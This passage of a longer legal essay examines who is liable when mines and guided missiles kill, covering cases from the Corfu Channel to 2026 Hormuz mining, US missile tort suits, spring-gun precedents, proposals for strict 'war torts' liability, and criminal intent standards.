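The court drew its inferences from Albania's behaviour and from the coastline. Albania was watching the channel so closely that it had fired at British cruisers in May. After the minesweeping, it protested about the British ships but not about whoever had mined its waters. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. Court-appointed experts went to one of the lookout posts on a moonless night and had a blacked-out boat sail past. They could hear its engine at 1,800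 metres and see it at up to about 1,900.

This is strong evidence that the guards could have seen the minelayers, but weaker evidence that they did, because the experts assumed a "normal look-out". If the guards had been asleep, Albania would have been careless without knowing about the mines. Its silence afterwards makes that less likely. In the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

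The court based Albania's duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity", the freedom of navigation, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. It did not rely on Hague VIII, which applies in wartime. Albania's obligations depended on how much time it had. If someone had laid the mines the night before, it might have been impossible to notify all shipping. But a lookout reported the warships at about 1 p.m., almost two hours before the first mine exploded, and the coastguards could have warned the ships in that time.

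In December 1949 the court set the compensation at £843,947, but Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s. The judges also found unanimously that Britain's minesweeping in November 1946, which Albania had opposed, violated Albanian sovereignty. So a state whose ships have hit mines is not always allowed to clear them itself, which makes the coastal state's duty to warn more important.

### Nicaragua's ports

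In early 1984, ships of several countries hit mines in Nicaragua's ports. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice found that people working for an American government agency had laid them, with President Reagan's authorisation. The United States had issued no warning. According to an affidavit by Edgar Chamorro, a former leader of the Contra rebels, a CIA officer had given him a press release in which the rebels claimed to have laid the mines.

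Twelve of the fifteen judges found that laying the mines was unlawful, and fourteen found that failing to disclose the mines' locations was unlawful. The fourteen included the American judge, Stephen Schwebel, who disagreed with the majority on most other points. He thought the United States might have been entitled to use force against Nicaragua in defence of El Salvador, but that this did not excuse it from warning other countries' ships. A state with a good reason to lay mines must therefore still warn bystanders.

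The court avoided the weaknesses of Hague VIII by relying on the humanitarian principles behind it, which applied even though the convention itself did not. But the judgment was not enforced. The United States had withdrawn from the proceedings, and Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a change of government.

### When nobody can prove who laid the mine

The *Oil Platforms* case, unlike the Corfu Channel case, depended on who had attacked. During the Iran–Iraq War, the US Navy escorted Kuwaiti tankers that had switched to the American flag. In October 1987 a missile hit one of them, the Sea Isle City, in Kuwaiti waters. In April 1988 the American frigate Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine in the Gulf and nearly sank. Each time, the United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms. Because it claimed self-defence, it had to prove that Iran had attacked it.

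The International Court of Justice (2003) found the evidence insufficient in both cases. American divers had recovered moored mines near the site, with serial numbers matching those of other Iranian mines. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because Iraq had been laying mines too. A Just Security analysis from March 2026 nonetheless states as fact that Iran laid the mine. That may well be right, but investigators could match serial numbers only on the mines they recovered, and the mine at issue had exploded.

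The court also commented on the missile, which the United States said Iran had fired from more than 100 kilometres away. If so, the judges reasoned, it "could not have been aimed at the specific vessel" and could only have been programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. William Taft, then the State Department's legal adviser, objected that requiring an intention to hit a specific country's ships would reward indiscriminate attacks.

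His objection is a good one if the remark means that people who fire blindly are less accountable. But the judges were deciding whether the United States had been the victim of an armed attack that entitled it to strike back, not whether anyone may fire a missile into a harbour full of merchant ships. Under the rules on launching an attack, uncertainty about what the missile would hit would count against the people who fired it. In this case, the uncertainty only made it harder for the United States to show that they were attacking Americans.

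Neither side won any money. The court found that the American attacks were not justified, but it rejected Iran's claim because the attacks had not interfered with the trade that a treaty between the two countries protected. It also dismissed the American counterclaim.

Because mines are so hard to trace, a government can blame them for attacks it made by other means. At Nuremberg, British prosecutors presented the German naval staff's war diary. An entry from January 1940 records Hitler's decision that submarines could attack any ship in the Bristol Channel without warning. Publicly, these attacks were to be "given out as hits by mines". The tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, had broken the rules of submarine warfare. It did not base his sentence on this, partly because the British and Americans had also sunk ships without warning.

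The trick worked because a torpedo requires a captain who chose the target, while people could regard hitting a mine as bad luck. A strict duty to announce danger zones would make the trick harder, because a government that blamed a mine outside any announced zone would be admitting that it had failed to warn shipping, unless it could say the mine was someone else's.

### Liability without identifying the culprit

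In *Albekov v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered mines near a village in Chechnya that had killed two men and injured a third in October 2000. The villagers blamed Russian soldiers, and the government blamed rebels. The court ruled that it did not need to decide who had laid the mines. The authorities knew about them but had not tried to locate and disable them, fenced off the area or given the villagers proper warnings, so Russia had violated the right to life.

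This resembles the Corfu Channel judgment but requires more. Albania failed to warn ships, while Russia should also have looked for the mines and kept people out. That standard seems reasonable for a state that controls the land and has an army there. The standard would be harder to apply to a government that had just recaptured hundreds of villages, and a court would have to ask which ones it could have reached in time.

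The UN Compensation Commission, which the Security Council set up after the 1991 Gulf War, used a simpler rule. Iraq was liable for any direct loss from its invasion and occupation of Kuwait. The commission's governing council decided that this included losses from "military operations or threat of military action by either side". A family whose house had collapsed in an explosion had to show that the war had caused the collapse, but not which side's bomb was responsible. The council also extended the filing deadlines for people later injured by mines or other leftover munitions.

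Iraq paid about $52 billion out of its oil revenues, finishing in 2022. Making an aggressor pay for the damage from both sides' weapons is fair to the victims and avoids thousands of disputes about whose weapon a metal fragment came from. But it gives the other side less reason to use munitions that fail less often, because the aggressor pays for the failures. The rule also required a defeated state with oil and a Security Council that agreed on who had started the war, and few wars end with both.

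### Military necessity and the withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention

Nearly all these duties make mines less useful to the army that lays them. A warning helps the enemy avoid the mines, a timer may run out before the attack comes, and a fence needs guards. The treaties allow for military need with phrases such as "as soon as military exigencies permit", except for the Ottawa Convention, which makes no such allowance.

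Five countries have now left the Ottawa Convention: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined and has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. The five governments argue that a small army needs every means of slowing down a large one.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. The drafters presumably foresaw that a state would most want to use the mines during a war. In July 2025 Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the convention, which has no provision for suspension. Several other parties objected.

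Ukraine's failed offensive in 2023 partly supports the military argument. Deep Russian minefields slowed the attackers and left them exposed to artillery and drones. But many of those mines were anti-vehicle mines, which the Ottawa Convention never banned. Anti-personnel mines mainly make it harder for soldiers to clear the anti-vehicle mines by hand. That is a real advantage, though smaller than the offensive as a whole suggests. Against this, the Landmine Monitor, a yearly report published by campaigners, counted more than 6,000 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 2024. About nine in ten of those whose status was known were civilians.

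The five countries still have the continuing duties after withdrawing, because Amended Protocol II still binds all of them. Estonia, for example, may now lay anti-personnel mines along its border, but it has to record them and either guard the minefield or use mines that switch themselves off. If it prepares the minefields in peacetime, with fences and good maps, the danger to its own civilians could be fairly small.

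The weak point is a Russian invasion. The protocol excuses an army from guarding and clearing a minefield if enemy action forces it out of the area. The forces that take over must then protect civilians from the mines "to the maximum extent feasible". So in the situation Estonia would lay the mines for, the safety of Estonian farmers would depend on Russian soldiers, who might not have the maps. Self-deactivating mines would still protect the farmers. The governments that left could show they take their remaining duties seriously by buying only mines of that type.

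### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

No such protocol covers the mines that Iran laid in the Strait of Hormuz after the United States and Israel attacked the country in early 2026. Chatham House's *The Strait of Hormuz, shipping, and law* (2026) explains that Iran may lawfully attack American and Israeli warships during the conflict, and perhaps merchant convoys under American escort. It may not directly attack neutral merchant ships. Iran therefore has a plausible military reason for laying mines, and the "sole object" wording of Hague VIII would hardly prevent it from doing so. But about 138 vessels a day had used the strait in 2025.

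According to a second Just Security analysis, mining an international strait is not unlawful in itself, but it becomes unlawful if it effectively denies neutral ships passage. The analysis adds that nobody, including Iran, knows the full extent of the mining. *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026), however, reports Iran's claim that only it knows where the mines are. If Iran does know, it could have told neutral ships, and if it doesn't, it failed to keep the records that any useful warning requires. Iran signed Hague VIII but apparently never ratified it, so the case against it rests mostly on the customary principles from the Nicaragua judgment.

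The United States, Iran's enemy, did much of the clearing. In late August Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, announced that divers, Navy SEALs and aircraft had cleared the recognised shipping lanes. The work had taken four and a half months. President Trump had gone further and declared all international waters in the strait free of mines. But the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, was still warning of drifting or uncharted mines (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*). Iran and Oman had announced their own plan for joint mine clearance (Schuler, 2026, *Iran and Oman Unveil Framework for Future Management of Strait of Hormuz*). In September traffic was still about 90 percent below its pre-war level, though missiles and drones were also keeping ships away.

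Since then the dispute has been about whether ships are hitting mines at all. In September Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that the tanker El Gaia had struck one. The American military replied that an Iranian missile had disabled the ship in August and that an Iranian drone had hit it again in September. *U.S. Rejects Iran’s Mine Claim as Hormuz Shipping Threat Remains Severe* (Schuler, 2026) gives both versions. If the Americans are right, Iran was doing what the German naval staff had planned in 1940. Both governments have an interest in their own version, but inspectors could probably settle the matter by examining the damage. A moored mine usually breaks a hull below the waterline, while a drone normally hits above it. In the Corfu Channel case, experts identified the type of mine largely from the damage to the ships.

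By November the Guards were claiming mine strikes almost daily, but naval experts were sceptical, according to *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026). On 25 November the Guards said that two tankers had hit mines and caught fire, and Iran warned other ships to coordinate their passage (*Iran says ships hit mines in Hormuz, warns vessels to coordinate passage*, Oman Observer, 2026). On 3 December the Guards reported another explosion, on the southern route near Oman that American forces use for escorted tankers. Independent maritime agencies did not immediately confirm it, and the Pentagon had declared the route clear at the end of October (*Strait of Hormuz tanker explodes after sea mine strike, Iran says*, Inquisitr, 2026).

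The duty to warn is meant to protect neutral ships, but a warning can also push them onto a route that the minelayer controls. Iran either has left live mines in a busy shipping lane or is using the fear of mines to close a safe one, depending on whether the claims are true. The Guards' statement of 3 December did not identify the tanker. Hague VIII requires a notice of the danger zones, and a notice with coordinates would at least let other navies check them.

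## Civil claims against makers, states and people who set automatic devices

A shipowner whose tanker hit a mine, or a widow whose husband died in a missile strike, may care more about who will pay than about who broke which treaty. But the victims lost the best-known lawsuits over missiles, usually before any court considered whether someone had been careless.

People injured by spring guns, a much older automatic device, did better in court. A spring gun is a firearm that a landowner rigs to fire when an intruder touches a wire or opens a door. Judges in England and America came to treat its shot as the landowner's own act, even when the landowner was absent. So the missile victims probably did not lose merely because a machine completed the attack.

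### The Maverick that killed six Marines

On 29 January 1991, during the Gulf War, an American A-10 aircraft fired a Maverick missile near the border between Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. The pilot locks this version's infrared seeker onto a target before launch, and the missile then guides itself. It hit a light armoured vehicle that was carrying US Marines towards Iraqi forces, and killed six of them.

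The families had little chance of winning a suit against the government. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), American courts have refused claims against the government for injuries that arise from military service. The families instead sued Hughes Aircraft, which made the missile, alleging that a manufacturing defect had caused it to stray from its intended target. Judge Letts of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the suit, *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (1993), before the families could obtain evidence from the company.

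His first ground was the government contractor defence, which comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash in training. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required one that opened outwards. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

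1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
2. the equipment conformed to them, and
3. the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

Choosing a military design means weighing safety against performance and cost, and nobody can sue the government for how it makes that choice. If suppliers were liable for it instead, they would raise their prices to cover the expense. Suppliers therefore have a defence when the government chose the design. But if the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature.

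The families had tried to avoid *Boyle* by alleging a manufacturing defect. A design defect is present in every missile built to the approved plans. A manufacturing defect is a departure from those plans, so a missile that has one seems to fail the second condition by definition.

Letts extended the defence to the Maverick anyway, for two reasons. One was that the missile was technically advanced and had no civilian counterpart. He thought that even a trial about workmanship would expose its secret design. He also thought that the government was involved in production through security clearances and quality control, and might have knowingly accepted a faster or cheaper process that produced more faulty missiles.

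His other reason would apply to any weapon used in combat. Manufacturers afraid of lawsuits might delay deliveries to the front. Soldiers might have to collect evidence on the battlefield and testify against one another, and a jury would have to decide whether a death was caused by a manufacturing defect or a bad order.

Letts added two alternative grounds. The government had invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. Letts held that without that evidence, the families could not prove that a defect had killed the Marines, and Hughes could not defend itself by showing, for example, that the pilot had made a mistake. He also held that the case raised a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president, because a court would have to examine the orders given to pilots and ground troops.

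Some of this fits the facts poorly. Letts acknowledged in a footnote that, as far as anyone knew, manufacturers had made all the Gulf War equipment in peacetime, so nobody had rushed this Maverick to the front. There was also more evidence than usual. The military had left the scene undisturbed and recovered part of the missile, and photographs showed its serial number. A former Hughes manager said this was enough to trace how the company had built it.

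The secrecy argument is stronger. According to the secretary of the Air Force, Mavericks hit their targets 90 percent of the time, so a miss did not necessarily mean that the missile was badly made. To show that this missile was worse than a normal one, the families would have needed to know how and why normal ones miss, and that information could also help an enemy.

### The Vincennes and the case against damages in combat

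Letts took much of his argument about combat from a case about Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States for negligence and the companies behind Aegis, the ship's computerised air defence system, for design defects.

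In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument that the case raised a political question. American courts had judged wartime decisions before. In 1900, the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy must return two fishing boats it had seized from Spaniards. But the Ninth Circuit dismissed the claim against the government under the combatant activities exception to the Federal Tort Claims Act. The Act allows many negligence suits but excludes those that arise from combat "during time of war". Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the judges held that a significant armed conflict was enough. They also applied the exception to claims under a separate statute on public vessels, although that statute doesn't contain one.

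Damages are normally meant to make people more careful, compensate victims and punish wrongdoers. The judges thought none of these purposes suited combat. Congress did not want sailors to worry about lawsuits while deciding whether to fire at an approaching aircraft. It would also make little sense to compensate only the few people harmed by American negligence when both sides were deliberately harming so many other innocent people. And few Americans would want to punish servicemen for mistakes they made while protecting their own lives.

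The first reason is the most convincing, but it applies mainly to the crew. The engineers who designed the Vincennes's displays had years to think about how a frightened operator might misread them, and the prospect of a lawsuit might have made the engineers think harder. The more a weapon does by itself, the more its designers decide in advance, and the less this reason supports protecting them.

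The argument about punishment is weaker because the relatives had sued the government and several companies, so no sailor would have had to pay. The argument about compensation would justify paying hardly anyone, and the government went against it by paying relatives of the dead.

Private companies have no sovereign immunity, so the judges needed a different reason to reject the claims against the makers of Aegis. They held that neither the government nor its suppliers owed a duty of care to the people against whom American forces direct an authorised attack. They wrote that the purpose of Aegis was surely not to protect enemy forces "or persons associated with those forces". That phrase does not fit airline passengers well, and anyone buying a system to distinguish fighters from other aircraft presumably also wants it to keep the crew from shooting at airliners.

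The relatives might have lost to the manufacturers even at a full trial, because the Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had tracked the Airbus climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

### State secrets and a training accident

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark with two Exocets, which are fire-and-forget missiles, in the Persian Gulf. The attack killed 37 sailors. David Zuckerbraun, the administrator of one sailor's estate, sued the companies that had supplied the ship's defences, including the Phalanx, an automatic gun meant to shoot down incoming missiles.

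In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corp* (1990), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut dismissed the suit because it involved both state secrets and a political question. She did not rule on the companies' "novel arguments" for immunity. On appeal, in *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1991), the Second Circuit relied on state secrets alone. Zuckerbraun would have had to show what the Stark's weapons were meant to do, whether the crew had tried to use them, and whether they had failed because of the makers' negligence, but all the relevant data were classified. A trial judge also dismissed another suit over the Stark because of state secrets, and that case went to the Fifth Circuit.

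By most accounts, the Stark's crew had left the Phalanx gun on standby. If so, Zuckerbraun might well have lost his claim about the gun even with access to every document.

A later case extended the privilege further. On 2 April 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a US Navy jet over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. His widow sued Raytheon, which made the Patriot, arguing that a malfunction had caused the system to misidentify the jet as an enemy missile and that Raytheon knew such errors were common. In *White v. Raytheon Company* (2008), Judge Stearns of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts accepted that she could make an initial case from public information, but dismissed the suit because Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing secrets.

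Raytheon wanted to argue that the Army had known the Patriot's limits and accepted them. It also blamed the operators, who could have ordered the missile to destroy itself at any point before impact, and pointed out that an AWACS radar aircraft was correctly tracking White as friendly. If all this was true, the widow should perhaps have lost at trial. She lost without one, so the public cannot tell whether her claim was sound.

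On 1 October 1992, during a NATO exercise off Turkey, an officer on the American carrier Saratoga decided to simulate a missile attack on nearby ships. Officers woke the team in charge of the Sea Sparrow missiles and did not tell all of them that this was a drill. When an operator gave the command "arm and tune", the console crew took this as an order to arm real missiles, but the supervising officers did not realise what the phrase meant. Two Sea Sparrows hit the Turkish destroyer Muavenet and killed five people.

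About 300 Turkish sailors sued the United States. In *Aktepe v. USA* (1997), the Eleventh Circuit dismissed the case as a political question. The judges reasoned that to decide whether the Navy had been negligent, a court would have to say how "a reasonable military force" runs a drill, and they knew of no legal standard for weighing safety against realistic training.

This is hard to accept, because the court in Kaohsiung answered a similar question about a drill with live missiles, separately for each of three defendants. American courts have also allowed suits over naval collisions and over an air disaster during a military training mission, as the Ninth Circuit pointed out in the Vincennes case. The Eleventh Circuit's argument about foreign policy was better, because the victims served an ally whose government could raise the matter with Washington. In 1993 the United States transferred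 a replacement frigate to Turkey, which named it Muavenet, but the transfer did nothing for the injured sailors.

### What the Supreme Court changed in 2026

American military suppliers now have less protection than Hughes had. In 2016 a Taliban operative blew himself up at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan, and killed five people. He worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries and sued Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber. The Army's investigation had found Fluor primarily responsible.

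In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected Fluor's argument that nobody could sue a contractor over activities that were part of combat operations. They held that the combatant activities exception does not itself cover contractors. At most, contractors can share the government's protection when they are sued over a decision that was really the military's. Hencely was suing Fluor for conduct that the military had neither ordered nor authorised.

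The case did not involve a missile, and the majority mentions neither *Bentzlin* nor *Koohi*. But its reasoning seems to remove the first ground on which the Marines' families lost. If the Maverick had a manufacturing defect, the government presumably had not ordered that defect. Hughes could no longer win just because the Marines died in combat, though it might still win by showing that the government had knowingly accepted the defect. The makers of Aegis would be in a stronger position than Hughes because the relatives objected to the system's design, and *Boyle* would probably still protect the makers if the government had approved that design.

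Justice Alito, for the three dissenters, warned that a contractor would defend itself by blaming the military, so a jury would end up judging military decisions. Raytheon's defence in the Patriot case suggests this worry is realistic. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone* (2026) notes that Congress could pass a law to restore the broader protection.

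Another ruling, two months earlier, makes it harder for contractors to end lawsuits quickly. According to Manfredi (2026), in *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor "Immunity" Are Not Immediately Appealable*, if a judge rejects contractors' defence that they were following the government's directions before trial, they must wait for a final judgment to appeal. This gives them more reason to settle.

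Neither ruling weakens the state secrets privilege. If the Marines' families sued today, they might overcome the contractor defence but still lose because the Maverick's design was secret.

### Payment without a judgment

Many of these families received money anyway. The United States paid the estates of the airliner's passengers but, according to a concurring judge in the Vincennes case, "made a point" of not acknowledging any wrongdoing. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims, about $249,000 each, as part of a settlement that ended Iran's case at the International Court of Justice. Iraq paid more per death for the sailors it had killed on the Stark. The District of Connecticut judge put the total at $27,350,374, or about $739,000 for each of the 37 dead. The difference probably had more to do with bargaining between governments than with how careless anyone had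 been.

On 4 October 2001, Ukrainian forces in Crimea fired an S-200 air-defence missile at a target drone during an exercise. According to Flight International, the missile missed the drone and locked on to Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, a Tu-154 airliner flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk. All 78 people on board died.

The S-200 uses semi-active homing, so it could have homed in on the airliner only if the launching side's radar beam was on the plane. Turning the beam off might have saved the plane, but the people on the ground may not have realised what their radar was pointing at.

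Ukraine at first denied that its missile was involved, but a year later the head of its commission of inquiry admitted responsibility and promised compensation (RFE/RL, 2002). According to the Kyiv Post, Ukraine paid the relatives $15.6 million between 2003 and 2005, or $200,000 for each person killed.

Some Israeli families refused the money and sued. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Court Decides Missile Not Behind Crash* reports that an appeals court in Kyiv rejected a claim by four families for $1.1 million each. The headline is misleading, because the judges did not consider what had caused the crash. They upheld a ruling that the Moscow-led investigators' findings did not support their conclusion about the missile.

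The government's lawyer went further and said the missile could not have hit the plane. He pointed to contradictions in the investigators' papers. In one place they wrote that radar followed the plane until the warhead went off, and in another that control over the missile had been lost.

The airline also sued, for $15.32 million, and two courts in Kyiv rejected its claim. Ukraine had admitted through its commission that it shot down the plane, paid the relatives, and then told a court that it had not shot the plane down. A payment outside court can reach families who would never win a lawsuit, but the government can still change its account later.

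### Spring guns

Judges ruled on unattended weapons long before guided missiles existed. In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), a man entered an English wood to gather nuts, although he knew of notices warning of spring guns there, and one of the guns shot him. The court held that he could not recover damages because he had knowingly exposed himself to the danger.

In *Bird v. Holbrook* (1828), Holbrook had set a spring gun in his walled garden after thieves took flowers from it. He deliberately put up no warning sign because he wanted to catch them. The gun shot Bird, a young man who had climbed the wall to retrieve a neighbour's peahen, and Bird won damages. Chief Justice Best, who had also sat in Ilott's case, said that anyone who set spring guns without notice was "guilty of an inhuman act". Parliament had banned most spring guns in 1827, after Bird's injury.

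The best-known American case is *Katko v. Briney* (1971). After repeated break-ins at their unoccupied farmhouse in Iowa, Edward and Bertha Briney tied a shotgun to a bed, aimed it at leg height and wired it to fire when the bedroom door opened. In 1967 Marvin Katko entered the house to take old bottles and jars, and the gun severely wounded his leg when he opened the door. A jury awarded him $30,000, a third of it in punitive damages, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award.

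The Brineys were liable even though Katko was a thief and they were not there when the gun went off. An owner may not use a device to inflict harm that the owner could not lawfully inflict in person, and nobody may shoot someone in the legs to protect a few old jars. The Iowa judges also quoted a rule under which even a warning sign would not have entitled the Brineys to set the gun, which goes well beyond *Ilott*.

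This reasoning resembles the rule that launching a missile counts as the attack. The Brineys did not know who would open the door or why, but they had decided that whoever opened it would be shot. If their ignorance had excused them, anyone who set such a trap could have escaped liability by leaving before the victim arrived.

### Immunity or automatic operation?

It is tempting to infer that the missile victims lost because of immunity, and that the automatic operation of the weapons had nothing to do with it. Comparing the cases helps to test this:

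| Accident | Could the launching side still stop the missile? | Whom the victims sued | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exocets hit the Stark, 1987 | No | Makers of the ship's defences | State secrets |
| The Vincennes shot down an airliner, 1988 | Yes, semi-active homing | United States and makers of Aegis | Combatant activities exception |
| Maverick hit the Marines, 1991 | No | Maker | Contractor defence, with state secrets and political question as alternatives |
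| Sea Sparrows hit the Muavenet, 1992 | Yes, semi-active homing | United States | Political question |
| S-200 hit Flight 1812, 2001 | Yes, semi-active homing | Ukraine | Insufficient proof |
| Patriot shot down a Navy jet, 2003 | Yes, according to Raytheon | Maker | State secrets |

Victims also lost when the launching side kept some control over the missile, which suggests that automatic operation was not the obstacle. None of the American judges reasoned that a missile's ability to find its own target relieved the people behind it of responsibility. The Ninth Circuit wrote that the combat exception applies "whether the missiles we employ turn out to be 'smart' or dumb".

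The inference is right about automation as a legal excuse, but "immunity" is too narrow a word for what defeated the claims. Only the claim against the government over the Vincennes failed because of sovereign immunity. The state secrets privilege excludes evidence, the political question doctrine bars the court from deciding, and the contractor defence displaces the state law on which the claim rests. All of these protect a government's decisions or information, and none would have helped the Brineys. Flight 1812 fits neither description, because the families lost on the evidence.

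Claimants recovered money more easily where these protections mattered less. McDonnell Douglas settled with Denmark over a peacetime accident, and Britain won damages from Albania before an international court in the Corfu Channel case. These cases fit the same pattern, but they are too few to prove much.

A difference in intent also weakens the comparison with spring guns. Holbrook and the Brineys meant to shoot whoever triggered their guns, so their victims did not have to prove negligence. Most of the missile victims were hit by mistake. Even if no protection had applied, they would have had to prove negligence or a defect, and some would have failed.

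Automation did not excuse anyone in these cases, but it can make that proof harder. It helped to put much of the evidence out of the victims' reach. A lawyer can question a sentry who shot the wrong person, but to find out why a Patriot system classified a jet as a missile, the lawyer needs the software and the test results, which the government may keep secret. Product liability claims over AI raise a similar problem, although the secrets are more often commercial.

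### War torts

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed a way around this problem. In *War Torts* (2016), she argued that an autonomous weapon might seriously violate the law of war without anyone intending the violation or being reckless about it. No one would then be criminally liable, so she wanted to make states liable for such violations as "war torts". Her second article, also titled *War Torts* (2022), extended the idea beyond autonomous weapons. Under this version, a state would have to pay for harm its armed forces did to civilians, even if the attack was lawful and no one was at fault.

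Strict liability is liability without fault. It is common for dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, and states have already accepted it for objects they launch into space. Under a 1972 convention, the launching state is liable for damage on the ground even if it took every precaution. In 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability.

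Under Crootof's scheme, the relatives in the Vincennes case would only have had to show that an American missile killed the passengers, which nobody disputed. The court would not have needed to examine what the crew saw on their screens or how Aegis worked, so the state secrets privilege would hardly have mattered. The scheme would have helped the Marines' families less, because it is meant for civilians.

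It would not solve every problem of proof. In Libya, investigators could not say who had launched each Kargu-2, and in the Gulf two navies were laying mines at the same time. A victim who cannot identify the responsible state has no one to claim against. A common fund could pay in such cases, but states that took good care of their weapons would be paying for harm caused by states that did not.

The size of the payments would also matter. In Learned Hand's formula, a state that thought only about money would put the expected payment in place of the loss. Suppose that an exercise has a one in 1,000 chance of bringing down an airliner with 78 people on board. At $200,000 per death, the expected cost is

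$$0.001 \times 78 \times \$200{,}000 = \$15{,}600$$

and the state would not spend $20,000 on clearing the airspace. At $1.1 million per death, the expected cost is $85,800, and it would. Even then, the money would come from the treasury, and the officers planning the exercise might never notice the bill. A military could deal with this by charging payments to the budget of the unit responsible.

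Critics could object that such payments put a price on killing civilians, and that a rich state can easily afford it. Crootof wants war torts to exist alongside war crimes, so a commander who deliberately attacked civilians could still go to prison. The objection is stronger for lawful attacks that kill many people, because the state would be free to repeat them after paying, although it can already repeat them without paying.

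Another worry is that an army could hide among civilians and leave its enemy to pay compensation for the resulting harm. Existing law forbids using civilians as shields, and a war torts treaty could make an army that did so pay a share. Collecting that share would be harder, particularly from an armed group rather than a state.

A scheme that covered only autonomous weapons, as Crootof first proposed, might also lead states to choose the more dangerous option. If a state had to pay when a self-guided missile hit the wrong target but not when a pilot did, it might send the pilot even when the missile was less likely to hit a school. The 2022 version largely avoids this by treating all weapons alike.

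The strongest objection to strict liability is that states would have to agree to it. The states that use the most force would expect to pay the most, and they can already choose when to make ex gratia payments and how much to offer. Iraq accepted liability for nearly all the losses from its invasion of Kuwait only after it lost the war. States accepted strict liability for space objects when few of them had any in orbit and accidents on the ground were rare, but many states have missiles, and accidents with them are not rare.

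## Criminal guilt and the argument that nobody is responsible

A state liable for war torts would have to pay even if everyone in its armed forces had behaved well. Criminal guilt is individual and requires more than causing a death. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), a commander or programmer who contributed to an unlawful attack must also have acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. Someone who launches a weapon that later picks the wrong target often didn't intend or know that it would kill those people, and wasn't reckless about the risk to them. Some philosophers have concluded that sufficiently independent weapons will cause deaths for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

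### What a court must prove about the accused's mind

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for war crimes under the Rome Statute, a treaty. Article 30 requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Judges at the court have interpreted that last phrase as requiring virtual certainty, so knowingly taking a serious risk is usually not enough.

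The crime of attacking civilians is stricter still, because it covers only people who intentionally direct an attack against civilians. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025; AWS means autonomous weapon systems) cites a 2008 decision in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga for this requirement of direct intent. A separate crime covers launching an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. An honest mistake about the target generally defeats both charges.

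The UN tribunal for the wars in Yugoslavia accepted less than intent when it tried Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at the people of Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. In 2003 the judges held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, but not merely negligently, and that an indiscriminate attack may count as an attack on civilians. The appeals judges raised his sentence from 20 years to life.

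For the weapons officer in the freighter example, a lot would depend on which of these standards the court applied:

| What the officer thought before firing | Rome Statute, attack on civilians | *Galić* standard | Ordinary criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wanted to hit the freighter | Guilty | Guilty | Murder |
| He saw a serious risk of hitting it and fired anyway | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty | Often manslaughter |
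| He never thought about it, but should have | Not guilty | Not guilty | Sometimes causing death by negligence, as in Taiwan |

The last column covers prosecution by the officer's own country. An enemy state cannot try a lawful combatant for killing that the law of war permits.

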